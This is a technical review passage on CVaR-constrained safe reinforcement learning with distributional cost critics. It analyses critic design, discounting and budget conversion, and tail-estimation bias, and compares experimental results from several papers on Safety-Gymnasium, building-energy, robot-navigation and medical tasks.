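In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with an implicit quantile network like the one in IQN. Keswani and colleagues use the same kind of critic but update the multiplier differently. "Langevin" in the name of their method refers to random noise that they add when training the reward critics. They train the cost critic without this noise because it made the critic's quantiles unstable.

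1. **Critic update.** Take a stored transition and draw two random levels, τ and τ′. Subtract the predicted τ-quantile at (s,a) from c plus γ times the predicted τ′-quantile at (s′,a′). Apply the quantile loss for level τ to the difference.
2. **Tail average.** Draw several levels between 1 − β and 1, and average the predicted quantiles.
3. **Actor penalty.** Increase the predicted return minus λ times the tail average, plus the bonus for randomness.
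4. **Multiplier update.** Keep the total costs of recent episodes, compute their CVaR, and add h times its excess over the budget to λ.

For policy A, the quantile function is 0 up to level 0.9 and 100 above it, so an accurate critic gives a CVaR of 100. If a cost of 100 also occurs in 10% of the recorded episodes, λ rises by 75h, whereas a mean-based update would lower it by 15h.

A fixed set of quantiles is less exact. Tetteh and Fleming use 32 quantiles in one of their tests. A tenth of 32 is 3.2, and if we round this up to 4, the lowest of the four tail quantiles is at a level of about 0.89. For policy A this quantile is 0, so the four average 75. Yang and colleagues warn that smoothing the quantile loss near zero may also bias the learned distribution.

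Errors also accumulate when the critic builds each estimate from the next one. In the earlier example of ten successive 4% accident risks, repeated projection onto ten quantiles removed the risk from the estimated distribution. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) constructs target distributions from several steps of experience. Targets that span more steps need fewer projections between an accident and the decision that led to it, but they depend more on what happened in the sampled episode.

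The designer usually wants to limit the CVaR of an episode's total cost, from a random start, in the environment where the agent will work. Even a perfectly accurate critic estimates a different quantity, the CVaR of discounted future costs from one state and action.

### Discounted costs and whole-episode costs

Benchmarks often use a budget of 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps, while the critic uses γ = 0.99. A cost at step 500 therefore has a weight of only 0.0066 in the critic's estimate at the start of the episode.

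Yang and colleagues convert the budget by assuming that costs are spread evenly over an episode of T steps:

discounted budget = d × (1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T).

Here the converted budget is 2.5. If an episode's only costs come from 25 consecutive steps in a hazard, its total cost is exactly 25, but the discounted cost from the first of those steps is 22, almost nine times the converted budget. If the robot enters the hazard at step 500, the discounted cost from the start of the episode is only 0.15. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that costs are not spread evenly over an episode, but argue that the conversion should be roughly right because the method applies the constraint from every stored state, including those just before a hazard.

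The multiplier update of Keswani and colleagues is a better remedy because it uses undiscounted totals from real episodes. The multiplier then responds to the correct quantity, though the actor still compares actions by discounted tails. Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the weight at step 500 to 0.61, but according to the sample-size bounds, learning the distribution might then take up to a thousand times as many transitions.

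*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also constrains undiscounted episode costs and adds a remaining budget to the state. However, it divides this budget by γ at every step, which is correct only for a discounted total. If γ = 0.99 and each step costs at most 1, the discounted future cost is at most 100, but an unspent budget of 25 soon grows beyond that.

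### Risk from the current state and risk from the start

The CVaR from the current state leaves out costs the agent has already incurred and doesn't account for how likely it was to reach that state. As in the example of the repair and the gamble, a policy that is best for the whole run can therefore look too risky when evaluated from a state partway through.

Yang and colleagues call a policy safe only if its CVaR is within the budget from every state and action it visits. This can be too strict. Suppose 1% of episodes reach a state from which they always cost 100, and all other episodes cost nothing. The whole-episode CVaR at β = 0.1 is 10, within a budget of 25, but the policy fails the test because the CVaR from that state is 100.

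The multiplier update can be too lenient for the same policy class, because it averages over states instead of checking each one. Suppose the layout of the room determines the cost, which is 100 in a tenth of layouts and 0 in the rest. The CVaR is 100 from the bad starting states and 0 from the others, so the average is 10. λ therefore falls even if the critic is perfect, although the CVaR over all episodes is 100. In general, the average of the CVaRs from each starting state is never higher than the CVaR over all episodes, and is often much lower.

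Yang and colleagues argue that we can treat every visited state as a new start if discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and report that the method also works well when neither condition holds. The problem of averaging remains. Computing CVaR from whole episodes solves it, because episodes with bad layouts then count among the worst.

The actor needs a different remedy. Adding the remaining budget to the state, as He and colleagues do, lets the actor distinguish between situations with different past costs. Their multiplier update also uses real episodes, but it compares the budget with the sum of an estimated quantile and the mean cost, and that sum is not the CVaR. For policy A, their quantile estimate can settle anywhere between 0 and 100, because a tenth of episodes cost at least as much as any value in that range. If it settles at 5, the sum is 15 and λ falls. The budget methods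 of Bäuerle and Ott and of Ávila Pires and colleagues are better justified because they score the whole run directly.

### Hazards that the agent has never met

The critic's distribution covers only the kinds of random outcomes that appear in its data. A training run of a million steps contains about 1,000 full-length episodes. If a hazard occurs in one episode out of 10,000, the agent has about a 90% chance of never meeting it during training. A smaller β does not help in that case, because the tail of the learned distribution does not include the hazard's costs.

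When costs are bounded, missing a hazard this rare in training hardly affects the constraint. A hazard that has probability 0.0001 and adds at most 1,000 to the cost raises the CVaR at β = 0.1 by at most 0.0001 × 1,000/0.1 = 1. Unseen hazards are a serious problem when they add far more than 1,000 to the cost, or when they are more common in use than in training.

One remedy is to train several critics with different initial weights and use their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. McCarthy and colleagues do this for each quantile, but they subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the estimated cost, so that the agent explores actions it knows little about. They found that worst-case soft actor-critic could get stuck in the maze and take neither path, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one. To make an agent more cautious, we would add the disagreement instead.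 But critics trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that there is no hazard.

He and colleagues check the policy after training. For each test state, they compute a set guaranteed to contain every action the network could choose if each sensor reading were wrong by up to a fixed amount. They then measure the share of states in which the whole set stays within safety margins. The check covers sensor errors that never occurred in training, but only up to the chosen size and in the states tested, so it can't show how the policy would handle a kind of obstacle that nobody included.

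### Few samples in a small tail

At β = 0.1, an estimate from 100 episodes depends on only the ten most expensive. For policy A, the estimate is 100 if the sample contains at least ten expensive episodes and lower if it contains fewer, so it averages about 88. In general, the CVaR of a sample is too low on average, because the worst cases are often missing.

Smaller samples have a larger bias. In one set of tests, Tetteh and Fleming adjust the multiplier λ using the last ten episodes, so the CVaR at β = 0.1 is the cost of the worst episode. For policy A, all ten episodes have zero cost 35% of the time, and λ then falls. A longer window reduces this problem but includes more episodes from outdated policies.

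The critic can do better because a neural network can apply what it learns about a hazard in one state to similar states, but the critic's errors are still larger in the tail. If δ is the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles over all levels, Keswani and colleagues show that the CVaR error is at most δ/√β, or about 3.2δ for β = 0.1 and 10δ for β = 0.01. The bound is useful only if δ is small, and an agent can't measure δ without knowing the true distribution.

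Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest costs. This gives the critic more examples of costly events but can distort their probability. If a tenth of all stored transitions are costly and an action has a 10% chance of a costly outcome, that outcome follows the action 32.5% of the time in the training batches. This error makes the agent more cautious, but it can be removed by weighting each transition to undo the extra sampling. In another method, they use a larger tail fraction, 0.25, in the actor's penalty. For policy A this gives a CVaR of 40 instead of 100, so a larger fraction may require a smaller budget.

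Another option is to smooth the sample. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) place a small bell curve at every observed cost and compute CVaR from the resulting density. After limited tests, they warn that more samples may not improve the estimated distribution much when it has a heavy tail. However, they kept the width of the bell curves at 0.3 for data between 0 and 1, and more samples can't remove the blur this width causes.

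### When power tails matter

If the cost of each step is bounded, so is the cost return. It then can't have a power-law tail, and its CVaR is finite. This is the case in the usual navigation and speed-limit benchmarks, where each step's cost is 0 or 1, or a sum of a few such signals. For these tasks, two-peaked distributions like policy A's are a bigger concern than infinite variance.

Financial losses may have no practical limit per step, so the power-tail theorem can apply to an agent that trades or sells insurance. The accuracy of the normal formula then depends heavily on the tail fraction β. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. At β = 0.1, the true CVaR is 3.2 and the normal formula gives 3.0, which is close enough for many purposes. At β = 0.001, the true CVaR is 15 and the formula gives 4.4.

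If the tail index α is 2 or less, the variance can be infinite, and the normal critic then has no correct value to learn. The δ/√β bound for quantile critics also fails, because any finite estimate has an infinite mean squared error. If α is below 1, the CVaR is infinite at every tail fraction, so the policy exceeds any finite budget. The designer would then have to use a chance constraint, or cap the losses through insurance or a limit on the size of each trade.

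## What experiments on cost-tail constraints show

Most tests of safe reinforcement learning use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and report the mean cost of an episode. Tetteh and Fleming also measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which is the CVaR at β = 0.1. In the navigation tasks, a small robot drives to goals (PointGoal) or presses buttons (PointButton) and incurs costs when it runs into hazards. In the locomotion tasks, a robot receives more reward the faster it runs, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25. A policy counts as tail-safe if its CVaR is within that budget.

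### Five standard algorithms in navigation tasks

In the first study, Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms that constrain the mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian adjust a multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS build the constraint into each policy update. They ran every trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest costs.

| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at β = 0.1 |
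|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
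| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on average. The mean cost is also over budget in eight of the nine rows, so these agents failed to meet even the constraint they trained on. The paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, fits only CPO. The worst tenth of CPO's episodes accounts for 73% of its total cost, and the other episodes cost less than 6 on average. But CPO's return is about a ninth of what the three best algorithms achieved.

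The table is therefore good evidence that tail costs in these tasks are far over budget. It is weaker evidence about policies that do the task and also meet the mean constraint, because it contains none. Keswani and colleagues did train such policies, SAC-Lagrangian agents with a return of 15 and a mean cost of 20 on PointGoal1, but did not report their tail costs.

### Four ways to tighten the constraint

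In their second study, Tetteh and Fleming tried to bring the tail within budget on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They made 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and a single random seed, from four families of methods:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic estimates whether a violation lies ahead. Its target is the larger of the current violation (0 or 1) and the discounted estimate for the next state. In one version, the agent maximises return where the critic predicts that it can stay safe, and elsewhere minimises the predicted violation.
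- **Budget in the state (4 runs).** As in Sauté RL, the state includes the remaining budget. The four runs differ in the budget and the penalty for overspending.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The critic predicts only the mean cost, but λ responds to the CVaR of the last ten episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** A critic with 32 quantiles supplies a tail penalty for each action, and λ responds to the CVaR of whole episodes.

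None of the methods worked. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming compared 17 policies under the same test, one of them unconstrained. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only those with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, the multiplier and quantile methods had returns near zero and a CVaR between 200 and 420 at every setting.

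Adding a quantile critic was therefore not enough, even with a multiplier that responded to realised costs. But each configuration was run with only one seed, so the failure could well be due to chance.

### Speed limits are easier

For the locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC, the optimistic exploration method of McCarthy and colleagues. Their version, OQ-SAC, has three cost critics with 16 quantiles each and a fixed λ for each task. They compared it with two mean-constrained algorithms and with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), in the version that assumes normally distributed costs. Each cell below gives the return, then the CVaR at β = 0.1, averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

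| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

The average across runs can be below 25 even when one run is unsafe. One of the five OQ-SAC policies on Walker2d had a CVaR of 28.3, though OQ-SAC was safe in every run on the other three tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on every task. SAC-Lagrangian, which has no distributional critic, was safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d.

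A stricter limit on the mean cost also worked in single runs. With a target of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693, and with a target of 5 it became tail-safe on Hopper with a return of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian with a target of 5 was tail-safe on Hopper with a return of 1,319, but no target made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah. If costs are never negative, an agent that keeps its mean cost at or below 2.5 is guaranteed to be tail-safe, because its CVaR is at most 25. A stricter limit can also give up a lot of reward, and on HalfCheetah SAC-Lagrangian's return was 41% below OQ-SAC's.

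Tetteh and Fleming then removed parts of OQ-SAC. When the actor penalised the average of all 16 quantiles instead of the upper ones, every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper was still tail-safe, and the return on Hopper was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method. Removing the optimistic exploration also left every run safe. The actor therefore didn't need a tail penalty on these two tasks. Both variants still trained a quantile critic, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning the distribution helped in some other way.

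The size of λ probably explains this. On HalfCheetah, λ was 25 while the robot earned a reward of about 3 per step, so exceeding the speed limit lost more than it gained under either penalty. An agent that never speeds has a cost of 0 in every episode, so the mean and the CVaR of its cost are both 0.

It also makes the comparison with WCSAC hard to interpret. Tetteh and Fleming fixed WCSAC's λ at 5, against 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC, so its high costs on Hopper may come from a weak penalty as much as from the normal approximation. Adjusting λ during training may also make learning unstable. In one run on Ant, an OQ-SAC agent with an adjustable λ reached a return of 2,715 during training but ended at −628. The multiplier and quantile methods in the navigation study also adjusted λ, so similar instability could have contributed to their failure.

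However, OQ-SAC with a fixed λ did no better in navigation. On four tasks, its CVaR ranged from 204 to 468 and its average return was at most 4.6. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box, the mean cost was 20 and the CVaR was 204, so almost all of the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming report a ratio of 10.2 between the CVaR and the mean, but the worst tenth can't average more than ten times the overall mean when costs are non-negative, so the excess must come from rounding. This is another policy that was safe on average but useless, since its return was −0.1.

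### The evidence for distributional critics

McCarthy and colleagues give the clearest example of why to constrain more than the mean cost. In their maze, the short path costs 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, while the long path always costs 4. The budget is 5 and β is 0.05. If the guard is present with probability 0.1, the short path has a mean cost of 3.8, which is lower than the long path's 4, so any limit on the mean that rules out the short path also rules out the long one.

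In ten training runs per agent, SAC-Lagrangian took the short path every time, while WCSAC found the long path three times and ORAC eight times. With a guard probability of 0.15, WCSAC found it six times and ORAC all ten. Since WCSAC and ORAC both have a distributional critic, the difference between them shows the value of better exploration. The difference between either of them and SAC-Lagrangian shows the value of a tail constraint, though the maze is well suited to showing it.

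They also tested modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in which each episode had 400 steps, each longer than in the original, and a cost budget of 10. They trained each agent ten times for five million steps and ran 100 test episodes after each training run. WCSAC and ORAC were trained to keep the CVaR of the cost at β = 0.25 within the budget, while SAC-Lagrangian constrained only the mean cost.

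| | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1: return | 35.1 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| PointGoal1: mean cost | 15.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| PointGoal1: CVaR at β = 0.25 | 31.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1: return | 14.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| PointButton1: mean cost | 19.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| PointButton1: CVaR at β = 0.25 | 36.1 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

The risk-averse agents cut the tail by about two thirds and lost little return on PointGoal1. But SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its limit of 10 on the mean cost, so the table does not show what a successful mean constraint would have achieved. The tails also shrank proportionally less than the means. On PointGoal1, the worst quarter of episodes cost 2.0 times the mean for SAC-Lagrangian and 2.6 times the mean for ORAC. The risk-averse agents became more careful in general, which a lower limit on the mean might also have achieved. The ablations vary the amount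 of optimism and the number of critics, but none removes the distributional critic.

Keswani and colleagues tested Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic against five other algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs and 30 test episodes. They report that it had the lowest mean cost on all six locomotion tasks and one of the four navigation tasks, including one tie at zero with WCSAC. It also had the highest return among agents within the cost budget on four of the locomotion tasks. Because the reported costs are means, they give no direct evidence about the tail.

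Even the training objective was only mildly risk-averse, because Keswani and colleagues set β to 0.5, and the average cost over the worst half of outcomes is at most twice the mean. When they varied β while keeping the distributional critic, smaller values lowered the mean cost during training, while β = 1, which penalises the mean, often left it near or above the budget. The WCSAC agent they compared against also had a quantile critic with β = 0.5, so any advantage of their method over it must come from something else, such as the noisy training of the reward critics or the use of realised costs for the multiplier.

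WCSAC has a mixed record, partly because researchers have tested different versions under the same name. The version with a quantile critic kept the mean cost within budget on nine of the ten tasks of Keswani and colleagues. McCarthy and colleagues tested a version that estimated CVaR from quantiles in the original way, and it exceeded a limit of 10 at β = 0.5, with a CVaR of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1. When they used Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula instead and learned its threshold c, the figures fell to 9.0 and 13.0. This was a larger improvement than ORAC's exploration then added. Both versions learned quantiles, so what an agent does with the distribution can evidently matter a great deal.

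### Poor predictions and missing policies

A tail constraint can fail because the critic misjudges the tail, or because no policy can do the task while keeping the tail within budget. In the second case, a better critic would not help. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the second explanation applies to navigation. They observed that agents controlled the tail only where they could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high in return. One OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget in all of its HalfCheetah episodes, while on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

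This observation nearly restates the definition. Since a CVaR constraint limits how often episodes can exceed the budget, a useful tail-safe policy must produce mostly safe and useful episodes. How often a trained policy produces such episodes does not show what a different policy could do.

In a more informative test on PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards and trained OQ-SAC once for each number, with λ fixed at 0.06.

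| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

No trained policy was tail-safe, even with one hazard. A safe and useful policy almost certainly exists in that case, because a robot can surely drive around a single hazard and still reach most of its goals. A policy that copes with four hazards should do at least as well with two, but with two the agent earned no reward and its cost had a heavier tail than with four. Training therefore did not find the better policy with either one or two hazards. A larger λ might have been enough with one hazard.

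Results on the modified PointGoal1 task also suggest that better policies exist. McCarthy and colleagues set a budget of 10 over 400 steps, which allows the same cost per step as 25 over 1,000. ORAC's worst quarter of episodes cost 10.0 on average, so its worst tenth can't have averaged more than about 25, or 2.5 times the budget. The lowest figure in Tetteh and Fleming's first study is 4.4 times the budget. The comparison is rough because McCarthy and colleagues used longer simulated steps and trained for longer, but it casts doubt on the explanation that PointGoal1 has no good policy. It is less clear whether PointGoal2 and PointButton1 have one.

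The experiments also don't show whether the critics predicted the tail correctly. The obvious test is to run many episodes from a given state and action and compare the CVaR of their costs with the critic's prediction. Neither Tetteh and Fleming nor Keswani and colleagues report such a comparison. Keswani and colleagues instead take a falling quantile loss as a sign that the critic is accurate, but this loss compares the critic with targets built from its own estimates. In the earlier example of ten successive 4% accident risks, the ten-quantile critic matched its targets even though its estimates left out the accident risk entirely.

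The maze separates the possibilities better because the right policy is known. WCSAC failed to find it in seven of ten runs when guards were rare. If McCarthy and colleagues are right that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path, this poor prediction kept the agent from finding the right policy.

### Buildings, robots and patients

The same researchers tested ORAC in CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. The agent controls heating, cooling and a battery for a month, and random power cuts make it worthwhile to keep energy in reserve. The reward penalises demand on the electricity grid, and the cost measures departures from a comfortable temperature. Over ten training runs, the CVaR at β = 0.05 was 861 for SAC-Lagrangian, 700 for WCSAC and 703 for ORAC, against a limit of 720.

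This is a direct measurement of tail costs, but the tail differed little from the rest of the distribution. For all three agents, the CVaR was only 11% or 12% above the mean, so limiting the mean to about 640 would have worked almost as well. SAC-Lagrangian again exceeded its own limit, with a mean of 773. Meeting the constraint roughly doubled the penalty for electricity demand. During power cuts, ORAC still missed the comfort range in 65% of time steps, compared with 73% for SAC-Lagrangian.

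He and colleagues trained a robot to drive among eight obstacles and reported a collision rate of 1.7% in simulation. The best mean-constrained method had a rate of 4%, a difference of about one collision over five training runs and ten routes. In 500 trials, a physical robot reached its goal 90% of the time and collided 8% of the time.

They did not report the CVaR of its costs, and the cost signal is a poor measure of collisions. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within half a metre of an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode, so an episode with a quick crash can have a low total cost. The average cost in simulation was 1.5 and the CVaR limit was 10, which suggests that the limit was no longer affecting the policy by the end of training. When they changed β from 0.9 to 0.1, successes rose from 86% to 98.3%, but both settings used the quantile critic, so this comparison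 does not isolate the critic's effect.

In a driving simulator, Keswani and colleagues set a much stricter limit of 0.1 on the mean cost of an episode, where each collision or departure from the road costs 1. Their method and WCSAC, both with quantile critics, performed best, though no method met the limit. Enwerem and colleagues report that a CVaR penalty led to fewer collisions than risk-neutral training in a simulated robot task. These results are encouraging for risk-averse training, but collision counts and averages do not show how bad the worst episodes were.

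In the medical example, *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) plan treatment for high blood pressure. They group patients by cardiovascular risk and penalise differences between the return distributions of patients in the same group. (They call the penalty a 2-Wasserstein distance, but their formula is the Cramér distance.) They report more quality-adjusted life years than other learning methods, and more consistent results across patients. The penalty doesn't limit the tail for any one patient, because two patients with identical return distributions can both face a small chance of a fatal stroke.
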